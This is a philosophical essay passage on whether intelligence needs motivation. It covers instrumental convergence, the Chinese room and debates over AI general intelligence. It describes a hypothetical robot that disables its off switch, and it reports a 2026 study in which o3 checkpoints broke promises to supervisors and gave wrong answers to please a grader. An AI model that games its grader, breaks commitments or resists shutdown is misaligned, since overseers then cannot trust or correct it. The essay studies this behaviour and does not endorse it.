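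Neither answer brings human ambition back in. Humans who reflect on their goals sometimes conclude that they want less money and a quieter life.

Heylighen objects to the thesis for a different reason. He thinks that a mind needs values to tell what is relevant, so an agent with a single overriding goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and countless other things, as well as how its precautions might interact. Heylighen concludes that intelligence and values can't vary independently in language models, because these models learn their values together with their knowledge.

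Heylighen is probably right that an agent can't work everything out from its goal alone. But it doesn't necessarily need more final goals to narrow its search. AlphaZero picked out promising moves with winning as its only goal, and didn't come to value a strong centre or a safe king for their own sake. Chess is far simpler than the world, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that an agent with only one final goal can judge well what is relevant.

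### Being clever and wanting something

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to an end, and says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Guan quotes a similar remark from a later book, where Pinker describes rationality as what gets you the things you want. Pinker thinks people who fear that intelligent machines will seek power are generalising from our own species. Human reasoning evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, so it came with a wish to beat rivals and gather resources. A machine that engineers design need not have that wish.

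In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They think that drive evolved in social animals, for whom high rank meant food and mates. LeCun often gives orangutans as an example. He considers them almost as intelligent as humans, but says they have no wish to dominate others because they live mostly alone.

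Orangutans share more drives with us than LeCun suggests. They get hungry, and adult males compete for females, sometimes violently. "Almost as intelligent" is also generous, since even toddlers did better than orangutans on both physical and social problems. The example does support the modest claim that an ape can be clever without living in a hierarchy and climbing it, and the orangutans that passed the food-pointing test in Leipzig are evidence for this.

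Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that a wish for power is not part of intelligence. But it doesn't follow that a machine without that wish would never seek power.

### How a machine could seek power without a lust for it

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and earns much more than it would have by resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that plans two turns ahead climbs. For that agent, climbing is an *instrumental* goal, something it pursues only because it leads to something else.

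Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, calls this instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would have reason to keep existing, protect their goals from change, improve their own thinking and acquire resources.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way:

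1. If the robot goes straight to the kitchen, it succeeds 90% of the time.
2. If it disables its off switch first, it succeeds 99% of the time.
3. A program that simply picks the plan with the best chance of success picks the second.

The robot doesn't fear being switched off, and it would ignore its switch if the switch had no effect on the coffee. The same program would also leave the switch alone if people were likely to notice the tampering and take the cup away.

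Bostrom therefore dislikes Omohundro's word for such goals, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower has to resist. He compares pursuing them to filling in a tax return, which nobody has a drive to do. Nearly everyone does it, whatever they want from life, because not doing it causes trouble. Armstrong adds that a machine gathering power as a means to a goal would stop as soon as it found a better way to reach that goal, unlike someone who loves power for its own sake.

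Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state precisely how far such reasoning goes. He asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its final goals and treated every outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. If one door leads to outcome A and another lets the agent choose between B, C and D, three quarters of such agents would find their favourite behind the second door, so they should take it. If the second door led to 99 outcomes, 99% of them should.

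But if one door leads to A or B and the other to C or D, we can't use the argument to predict which one an agent will choose. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, but that it may be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. The idea is more useful when an agent has a good chance of getting almost complete power, since it could then bring about nearly any outcome. Other philosophers are more sceptical. Tarsney reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent goals but doesn't think power is one of them, and that David Thorstad finds the existing mathematical arguments unconvincing.

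LeCun doesn't expect any machine to have such a chance. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments in podcast interviews with LeCun and with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks humans can't control superintelligent AI forever. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argued that breakthroughs in AI spread so quickly that nobody will gain a lasting decisive advantage. If he is right, the case where Tarsney's argument is most predictive will rarely come up.

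Instrumental convergence also affects the second step of the argument from wealth and position, that a being that wants neither will not go after them. This is not quite true, because a being might want money only as a means. But pursuing money can also interfere with the goals it is meant to serve. The librarian needs enough money for rent and books, but a promotion would use up the evenings set aside for Thucydides. A clever being has a reason to get as much wealth as its goals require, which may be very little.

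### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and three colleagues suggest that perception, memory, language, social skills and the other abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise from trying to maximise a reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and watch other squirrels.

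The proposal that abilities come from pursuing a reward doesn't necessarily contradict Pinker, because it is mainly about where intelligence comes from. What builds an ability need not be part of it, just as exercise builds strength but isn't part of strength. If abilities do develop this way, wanting something looks essential to becoming clever, as it does in the argument from life and need. But the proposal is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't show that pursuing a reward is the only way to develop these abilities. A reward in a simple environment would probably produce very few of them.

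Silver and colleagues don't think the reward has to be a human one. They imagine an agent whose only reward is for collecting round pebbles. To get more of them, it might learn to tell pebbles apart, study the tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. Such an agent would look ambitious from outside, with its money, staff and influence, but it would want these only as a way to get more pebbles.

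## Imagined machines that converse without feeling

An agent could build a company to get more pebbles without enjoying them. Legg and Hutter would still call it intelligent, because they score only its performance. Many people find this hard to accept because they think a machine without pleasures or pains could at most imitate intelligence, however well it talked.

### A sonnet, and strawberries and cream

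The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed testing machines with an imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which.

One objection came from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a lecture that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson also wanted the machine to be warmed by flattery, charmed by sex and angry when it could not get what it wanted. He was asking for two separate things, feelings and human-like drives. A tortoise, for example, may well feel pain, but it does not respond to flattery.

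Turing replied that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. He said that people avoid arguing endlessly about this by following a polite convention that everyone thinks. He then imagined an oral exam about a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

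Turing's answer works well against anyone who demands certainty, but less well against someone who thinks that feeling is part of thinking and wants only reasonable evidence of it. We have better grounds than politeness for believing that other people feel, since their brains and bodies are like ours, and a machine would lack that similarity. So Turing shows that feeling is hard to test for, but not that thought is possible without it. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question about machines.

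Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having initiative, learning from experience, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. He thought someone might build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. The inability mattered to him mainly because it would make friendship between people and machines harder. Gottfredson's definition of intelligence includes learning from experience but not enjoying food, so a machine could fail at some items on the list without being any less intelligent.

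Machines were also supposed to be unable to make mistakes. A judge might spot the machine by its perfect arithmetic, so Turing expected a good player to make some errors on purpose to pass the test.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Human judges are easy to fool. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block recalls a short program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

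Block therefore leaves the judge out and considers a stricter definition, that intelligence is the *capacity* to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. He chose the word "capacity" with motivation in mind, because an intelligent machine might play dumb if it believed that acting intelligently was not in its interest. It would still have the capacity, just as the idle porter still has strength.

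He then describes a machine that fits the definition:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second party's remarks are sensible. To make the remarks consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence.
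3. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on.

The list would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is roughly 10⁸⁰. With 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible strings of 1,000 characters, less than a page of text. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

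A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, that still leaves 30⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷³⁹, conversations. The programmers can't save space by leaving out nonsense, because a judge may type it and the machine must have a sensible reply.

Block accepts that nobody may ever be able to build the machine. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if something unintelligent could in principle meet it.

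### What the lookup machine lacks

Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's against the first. Each game looks brilliant, but Jones contributes nothing to either.

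Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents did a lot to produce it. This is his reply to the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. AlphaZero is closer to such a machine than the lookup machine is, because nobody stored its best moves in advance.

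Block thinks that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He says the lookup machine's processing lacks "richness", but admits he can't say exactly what that is. The processing need not be human. If Martians behaved like us but processed information very differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

Block's argument does not depend on whether the machine has feelings. If each lookup gave the machine a little pleasure, it would still be repeating replies that other people wrote, and Block would have the same reasons for calling it unintelligent. If another machine worked out its replies by reasoning but felt nothing, his argument would give us no reason to deny that it was intelligent.

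The size of the list also limits what the example proves. A good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it remains useful evidence, because no machine in our universe could keep up a long, varied one just by looking up complete replies. Block warns against relying too much on this evidence. Real people misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine with a smaller list and tricks like Weizenbaum's might converse about as well as they do.

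Block also imagines a second machine, which calculates the movements of every particle in your body and types what you would have typed. He doesn't think this machine is intelligent either. This conclusion is harder to accept, because the calculation would have to follow every step of your reasoning, including steps that nobody had taken before.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published an argument that, if it works, applies to every computer program, however rich its processing:

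1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English.
2. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rule book, which tells him which characters to pass back.
3. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker.
4. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

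The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains Searle's point that computers manipulate symbols by rules without understanding what the symbols mean. He concluded that minds must result from biological processes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six main replies, and Searle answered each.

| Reply | Claim | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|
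| Systems | The man is only one part. The whole room understands Chinese. | Let him memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He is now the whole system, and he still understands nothing. |
| Robot | A program in a robot with cameras and arms could connect words with things. | The cameras only supply more symbols. |
| Brain simulator | The program could copy the activity of each nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. | A man who opened and closed water pipes in the same pattern would not understand Chinese. |
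| Combination | A robot with such a simulated brain would understand as a whole. | We would think so only until we found out how it worked. |
| Other minds | We judge other people's understanding by their behaviour too. | The issue is what understanding is, not how we detect it. |
| Many mansions | Engineers may one day build whatever it is that gives brains understanding. | Perhaps, but then the program alone would not be providing it. |

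Searle's answer to the systems reply is weaker than he thought. A man who had memorised the rules could discuss Chinese poetry in Chinese without being able to say in English what he had just said, as if two speakers shared one head and hardly communicated. The English speaker would notice no understanding of Chinese, but that proves there is none only if understanding must be something he would notice.

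This makes it hard to say what the argument is about. Searle says it is about understanding and other cognitive states. But he asks us to imagine what it is like to be the man in the room, so the argument also relies on our ideas about conscious experience.

Whether Searle's argument is also about intelligence depends on what we mean by the word. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, the contents of the rule book matter. Searle's argument does not distinguish between a book that only lists Block's stored conversations, which would not make the room intelligent, and one with rules for working out answers to new problems, which might.

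Searle did extend his conclusion to intelligence. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that computers literally have no intelligence and no motivation, and that we only treat them as if they did. He often pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation produces a real answer, which engineers can use to build a bridge that stands up. Solving problems seems more like doing a calculation than like a storm.

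### People who respond to what they say they cannot see

Some people with damage to the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, report seeing nothing in part of their field of view. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked one such patient, known as DB, to guess what was there. DB could point to spots of light and tell an X from an O far more accurately than by chance, and was surprised to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

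Patients with blindsight can detect simple things such as position, movement and the direction of a line, but they can't use the blind area to read a newspaper. They also mostly need a prompt, often a choice between two answers. A thirsty patient will not spontaneously reach for a glass of water in the blind area. The professor who waited for the first question also needed prompting, though his problem affected nearly everything he did.

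In an experiment published in 2008, a patient known as TN, whose visual cortex had stopped working on both sides, walked along a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything, although nobody had told him about the obstacles. Nicholas Humphrey spent years with Helen, a monkey who had lost nearly all her visual cortex. She learned to run around a room and pick up currants, but nobody could ask her what she experienced.

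In 1995 Block imagined a patient with *super-blindsight*, who has learned to guess what is in his blind field without a prompt. The knowledge that there is an X on the left comes to him like the sudden thought that he has left the oven on, and he has no visual experience of the X. He can use this knowledge however he likes.

Block used the example to separate two things called consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. Access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning, speaking and acting. In the blind area, real patients seem to lack the experience and most of the access, so we can't tell from their failure to reach for the water which of the two they would need to do so. The imagined patient has access without experience. If such a patient is possible, a person could reason about what is in front of him without visually experiencing it.

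Block knew of no real patient like this. Actual blindsight supports only the weaker claim that people can make some simple visual judgements without any experience they can report. Some researchers doubt even that, and suspect that patients have faint or strange experiences they hesitate to call seeing. These patients are also conscious in every other way. They hear the question, understand it and decide on an answer, so their cases can't show that a being with no experience at all could reason.

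### Must an intelligent being be conscious?

According to *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), Seth separates a machine's intelligence from its consciousness and worries less about machines suffering than about people wrongly giving them moral standing. A machine that was intelligent but not conscious could lead someone to make that mistake.

The physicist Roger Penrose takes the opposite view in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), arguing that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. His main evidence is a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose thinks human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding must involve something that no computer program can reproduce.

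Turing had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He accepted that each machine has questions it can't answer, but noted that nobody had proved human minds are free of such limits. A person who could answer a question that defeated one machine would not have outdone all machines at once. Even if Penrose were right that understanding isn't computation, he would still have to show that understanding requires awareness. Searle's argument depends on a similar link between understanding and experience, which many philosophers reject.

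Most people seem comfortable separating intelligence from feeling. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The survey defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. Among the public, 59% thought AI systems probably had intelligence already, while only 6% thought they probably had pleasant or unpleasant experiences. So at least 53% must have thought AI was already intelligent but did not yet have such experiences. By the same reasoning, at least 41% expected AI to become intelligent eventually but never to have such experiences.

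Respondents also said whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do various tasks at least as well as a skilled human.

| Task | Researchers who said yes | Public who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Chat convincingly online | 21% | 31% |
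| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

Both groups ranked getting rich last among the 13 tasks in the survey. Getting rich is a sign of intelligence in the argument from wealth and position, but few people think it requires any feelings.

In the same survey, 46% of researchers and 53% of the public said that sentience requires intelligence, and 54% of each group said that it requires motivation and action. Someone who gave these answers may still think that a being can be intelligent without feeling. Respondents also used the words loosely. Only 55% of researchers and 49% of the public said that sentience requires subjective experience, although having experiences is roughly what philosophers mean by sentience. Only 6% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, so the rest of the field may think differently.

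### A sense of justice without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a bolder claim, that a machine without any experience could in principle be a *person*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people count as full and equal members of society because they have two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair rules, apply them and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what makes one's life worthwhile.

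Understanding and applying rules seem to be purely intellectual abilities, but acting *from* a rule, and not merely in line with it, seems to require the right motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, however, think reliability is what matters to Rawls. A citizen who obeys the law only while it is convenient will stop when circumstances change, whereas a committed one will continue. Researchers could test a machine for this reliability by putting it in the majority in some simulated votes and the minority in others, and checking whether it stayed fair. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because a machine might behave better if it detected that it was being tested.

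For the second power, they describe an artist who cares only about the work and not about being happy. The artist clearly has a conception of a good life, though it doesn't involve feelings. A machine could similarly aim to learn as much as possible or to help the needy, and revise these aims over time.

One objection is that nothing can be good or bad *for* a machine that feels nothing, just as showing a profit isn't good for a spreadsheet. One reply is that this assumes a disputed theory of well-being, and that on other theories a life can go well through knowledge or achievement. The reply also relies on Rawls's rule that a political idea of the person must not depend on disputed theories. That rule may be a good reason not to settle a machine's rights by a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't show that a being can really care about something without feeling anything. The example of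 an artist who lives for something other than feelings doesn't show this either, because the artist still has feelings.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current AI systems have either of Rawls's two moral powers, and they expect future systems to acquire both only if engineers deliberately design them to. A sense of justice alone would not make a machine a person in Rawls's sense, because he thought someone with only that power would have no ends of their own to pursue, and so no reason to cooperate. A person must therefore want something, at least in the thin sense of having goals, but it need not be money, rank or company.

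## Language models

Machines that can talk about almost anything now exist. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text.

### Why a chatbot waits and an agent carries on

Developers usually train a language model in three stages:

1. The model goes through an enormous collection of writing and keeps predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make the right tokens more likely.
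2. Developers train the model on examples of good conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding three more questions to it.
3. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. This stage is called reinforcement learning.

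Researchers call the score a reward. The training program uses it to change the model, but the model gets nothing to eat or keep, unlike Hou the dolphin, who got fish for a new trick.

A plain chat model produces nothing until it receives a prompt, because it works by continuing existing text. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The calculation then stops until the user writes something else.

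An agent is the same kind of model inside another program that calls it repeatedly. If someone asks an agent to repair some software, the model writes a command, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the program reaches a limit.

An engineer could also add a timer that starts the agent every morning with an instruction to look for something useful to do. The agent would then seem to have initiative, but the timer wouldn't help it solve any problem it couldn't already solve when asked. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires initiative would have to say either that a timer can supply part of intelligence or that this isn't real initiative.

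### Two results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down is a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), the computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the speeds in the equations to infinity. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to turn the method into a complete proof.

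The other result concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set switches to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves three switches, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of *n* switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 switches and a trillion for 40. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the number of steps must grow exponentially for every method. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published work showing that this is false. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input.

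A person who did either of these things would count as highly intelligent under Gottfredson's definition. The models couldn't have looked up the answers, as Block's imaginary machine does, because nobody had written them down. But the results only show ability in mathematics and computer science, and a system can be brilliant at these and poor at something a child finds easy, as the nonlinear view of intelligence predicts. "No human input" describes how the model found the algorithm. It doesn't mean that the model had always wanted to know about 3-SAT, a problem people had cared about for decades.

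### The case for general intelligence

Months before these results, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They don't require perfection, or expertise in every field, because no human has either. They also think we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do, without examining their inner workings.

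Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. At the first level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a test at their university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The second level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues put the models of early 2026 at the second level. Results from the autumn are good evidence that models have since reached the third, at least in mathematics.

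Three of the requirements they reject bear on motivation, directly or indirectly.

Chen and colleagues argue first that intelligence doesn't require a body. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that people would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. Hawking is a poor example, because he had a living body with all its needs, so his case shows only that intelligence doesn't require much movement. Daniel Story, commenting on the same page, objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then call it biased to demand human tasks that involve a body.

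The second is autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, "understood as a system that produces accurate answers only when queried". In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence. An oracle that answers only when asked can be intelligent, and its silence between questions isn't evidence either way. But Block's lookup machine would also be an accurate oracle, so we'd still have to ask how an oracle finds its answers.

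Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues object to people in the industry who judge general intelligence by whether a system is profitable. Chen and colleagues regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. Judging a system's intelligence by a company's income repeats the mistake in the argument from wealth and position, which judges a person's intelligence by their income.

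### What the critics object to

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) calls their definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just those that need intelligence. Feser also says it can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. A stage magician's methods can produce only the appearance of magic, however convincing. On Feser's view, a computer's methods can likewise produce only the appearance of thought, because they respond to the shapes of symbols and never to their meaning. Feser holds that real intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

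None of this concerns motivation, because Feser's definition of intelligence doesn't include wants. If he is right, giving a computer every human ambition would not make it more intelligent. The comparison with magic is also weaker for proofs than for conversation. Exposing a conjuring trick shows that no magic happened, whereas a machine's proof is still a proof after a proof checker has examined every step. Feser can reply that only a human reader grasps what the proof means, but that raises Searle's question about understanding again.

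The second critic, Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence, also leaves motivation out. In *AI and the human mind* (2026), Vannacci argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat humans and language models as equally mysterious. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we built the models and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism already explains what they do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish general intelligence in a machine, Vannacci would want evidence of behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

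This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, humans would fail it too, and nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. "Predicting tokens" describes the form of a model's output and much of its training, but it doesn't explain how a particular model found a new way to solve 3-SAT. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

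Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous who disclaims any expertise, raises an objection about motivation. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge between fields, form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them flexibly. He complains that the Delphi comparison simply assumes the opposite.

He is right that the comparison is a weak argument. But "new goals" can mean two things. An agent trying to prove a theorem may decide to prove a simpler statement first, then give that up and look for a counterexample. These are new goals formed in response to a new situation, and a system that couldn't form them would be less intelligent. Giving up mathematics to study whales is different, because it means forming a new *final* goal. A person can reason well for years without doing that, and it's hard to see which problem they would fail to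 solve as a result.

### A machine without a will

*Where this is no will there is no way* (Thomson, 2023) is an interview about a book by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. According to the interview's abstract, Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will ever have anything like a human will, because AI consists of algorithms, algorithms are mathematics, and mathematics can't want anything.

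The book itself is Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Its main argument is about intelligence more generally:

1. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly with mathematics.
2. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a human is to reproduce this system in software.
3. Software needs a mathematical model of whatever it reproduces.
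4. So nobody can build such a machine.

Smith says that getting past these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*, 2022).

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, rejects this argument and compares Landgrebe and Smith's book to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. On step 1, he says they show only that no *known* mathematics can model such systems, not that none ever could. He thinks step 2 sets too high a standard, since engineers built aeroplanes without copying feathers. He adds that humans manage with rough and incomplete models of the world, so a machine doesn't need a perfect one.

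He was skeptical of chatbots, and wrote in the same review that they only look as if they reason. But later events count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim, which Rapaport quotes, that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Three years after their book came out, judges were picking GPT-4.5 as the human.

Rapaport's review is about intelligence and doesn't settle whether a machine could have a will. But the argument from algorithms skips a step. An algorithm, as a piece of mathematics, has no desires, but it doesn't follow that a machine running it can't have any, just as a cake has a taste although its recipe has none. A chess computer already has a goal in the thin sense, while the algorithm on paper never moves a piece. If "will" means felt desire, Landgrebe and Smith may well be right about today's machines.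 To conclude that these machines therefore lack intelligence, they would need to show that solving problems requires felt desire, and the argument from algorithms doesn't show that.

### Motivation without caring

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) treat motivation as part of intelligence. They take five well-known definitions of intelligence, including those of Gottfredson, Wechsler, and Legg and Hutter, and argue that an agent would satisfy all five if it had motivation, could make predictions, understood causes and learned from experience.

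This gives less support than it seems to for the view that intelligence requires drives, because Ma and Narayanan use "motivation" to mean that an agent ranks some states of its environment above others and moves towards the better ones. They count feelings, consciousness and the ability to create new goals independently as features of *human* intelligence, not of intelligence in general. They accept that a program which cares about nothing and merely follows orders can count as intelligent, provided it is good at reaching its goals.

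Ma and Narayanan use "motivation" to mean just a goal in the thin sense, a ranking of states of the world. In their view, a model that has learned only to predict text has no such ranking. It treats "the patient recovered" and "the patient died" as two strings of symbols, one of which is likelier to come next. People's ratings of its answers and a grader's score both add a ranking. Ma and Narayanan say that the ranking must come from something outside the symbols, which they call grounding, but this need not be a body or a struggle to survive. They regard survival as one difficult, long-running goal among others.

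Their main example is an agent on the internet that must make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as correcting code, compares how much different jobs earn and does more of the most profitable ones. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. If the agent succeeded, someone who judged intelligence by wealth would have to be impressed. Yet the agent would have no use for the money and would have tried just as hard to lose it if instructed to.

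At best, their comparison with five definitions shows that the four properties are enough for intelligence. To conclude that intelligence requires motivation, they would have to show that nothing without motivation could satisfy the definitions. They rightly say that problem solving and planning are directed at goals, but a system could adopt a goal just for the task, as a child does when taking a test and a chat model does when answering a question.

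### Do models want a good mark?

Some researchers have used experiments to study what models pursue. A model trained by reinforcement learning may come to aim at whatever its grader rewards, as a pupil may care about marks rather than history. This is hard to detect, because a pupil who cares about marks may write the same essay as one who cares about history.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the testing company Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two in the following way:

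1. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.
2. They had a language model write thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In these, the grader prefers one thing and somebody else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
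3. They trained one copy of each version on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The researchers gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing and follow the grader to please the users. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

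In the first tests, the preferences were trivial, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, while how they chose between the other parties changed much less. In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task.

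| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about its grader. Its written reasoning sometimes made the choice explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which a user asked for a random odd number and the model answered 4 after stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

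To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. It also gave a much higher reading for a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

So on these tasks the late version had a goal in the thin sense, because its beliefs about the grader determined which outcome it brought about. The experiment doesn't show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The versions they used also had none of the safety training that developers normally add before release.

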